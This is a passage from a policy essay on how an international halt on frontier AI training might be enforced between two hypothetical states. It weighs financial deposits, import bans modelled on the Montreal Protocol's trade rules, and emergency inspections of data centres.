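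In Gan's baseline, a deposit, like any certain penalty, would have to be worth at least 0.7 to deter an open breakout by itself. A deposit can also make up for weaker inspections. If a four-month closure cut the inspectors' chance of catching a secret breakout from 32% to 23%, a deposit of about 0.85 would restore deterrence, assuming the state lost it only when inspectors caught the breakout in time.

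These sums are enormous on Gan's scale, where a country's survival is worth 1. A government that thought a breakout was worth trillions of dollars would have to deposit trillions. China has foreign reserves of a little over $3 trillion, but it holds much of that in dollars, which Washington could already freeze. The United States has small foreign reserves and can create dollars, so it would have to deposit something else, and Congress would have to approve it.

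Large states also have reason to distrust anyone who holds a deposit. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, much of it in Belgium. Beijing would expect a European holder to side with Washington, and Washington would hardly trust a bank that depended on Chinese goodwill. A small deposit might still be useful if reputation and inspections were the main reasons to comply, but it would not keep either state in the halt by itself.

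### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators and aerosols. Its members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members. Brack's chapter on the protocol's trade rules describes a further step, in which members would list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those from non-members too. Non-members were exempt from the restrictions if they submitted data showing that they were complying anyway.

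The OECD called these trade restrictions novel. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for negotiators of a plastics treaty, says such rules are meant to encourage states to join and to stop outsiders from benefiting from other countries' efforts without making any of their own.

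Governments usually hesitate to carry out a threat to stop trading because doing so also hurts them. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), explains why the threat was credible in the case of CFCs. If only some countries stopped making them, production would move to the others and undo much of the treaty members' effort, so members gained by keeping outsiders' goods out. Once enough countries had joined, staying outside meant losing most of one's customers, so nearly everyone joined and members rarely had to use the restrictions.

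Barrett's reasoning applies well to a halt. If Orvia resumed training and sold a better model, Tamrin's AI companies would lose customers while the halt kept them idle. They would lobby for a ban on importing Orvia's new AI services, whereas exporters would lobby against a ban on selling to Orvia. Tamrin's threat to ban the imports would therefore be more believable than most economic threats. The ban should cover services built on any model trained in defiance of the halt and, like the Montreal rules, exempt outsiders that prove they are complying.

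The ban would be harder to apply to goods that Orvia designed or made with its new model, because an aircraft part designed by an AI model looks like any other. The protocol's members considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible.

Comparing a halt to the ozone treaty also makes the halt look easier to sustain than it would be, because CFCs were fairly cheap to replace. Victor, who studied enforcement for climate treaties, thinks most environmental agreements asked too little to need enforcement, which fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans applied to states outside the treaty and did little about cheating by members. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, while China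 was a member of the treaty.

### When a government thinks its survival is at stake

Import bans and public payments might matter to a government under commercial pressure, because they could keep idle data centres from causing a political crisis in which leaders look for a security reason to leave the halt. They would matter much less to a government that expected whoever came second in the AI race to be destroyed, because its gain from breaking out would not come from sales.

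A deposit would probably fail in the same way. Suppose Orvia is sure that Tamrin has secretly restarted and that the loser of a race will lose everything, including its survival. With the other baseline numbers unchanged, waiting is worth −0.2 to Orvia, and racing with an even chance of winning is worth 0.7. To keep Orvia from racing, the deposit would have to be worth 0.9, nearly as much as the country's survival. Similarly, the prospect of recovering its frozen reserves did not persuade Russia to end its war. Russia had not pledged those reserves and may not have expected to lose them, however, so the case is little evidence about deterrence.

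An emergency inspection is more promising because it deals with the fear directly. If Orvia could send inspectors to any Tamrin data centre within three days, it might learn that nobody there was training. But a clean result would not reassure a government that suspected a hidden site or feared a country outside the treaty, and the inspection would not help if Orvia's real aim was a decisive lead. Orvia's response to an offer of extra inspections and payments for idle data centres could help Tamrin judge its motives. A government that turned down both and still insisted on training would probably want the model itself.
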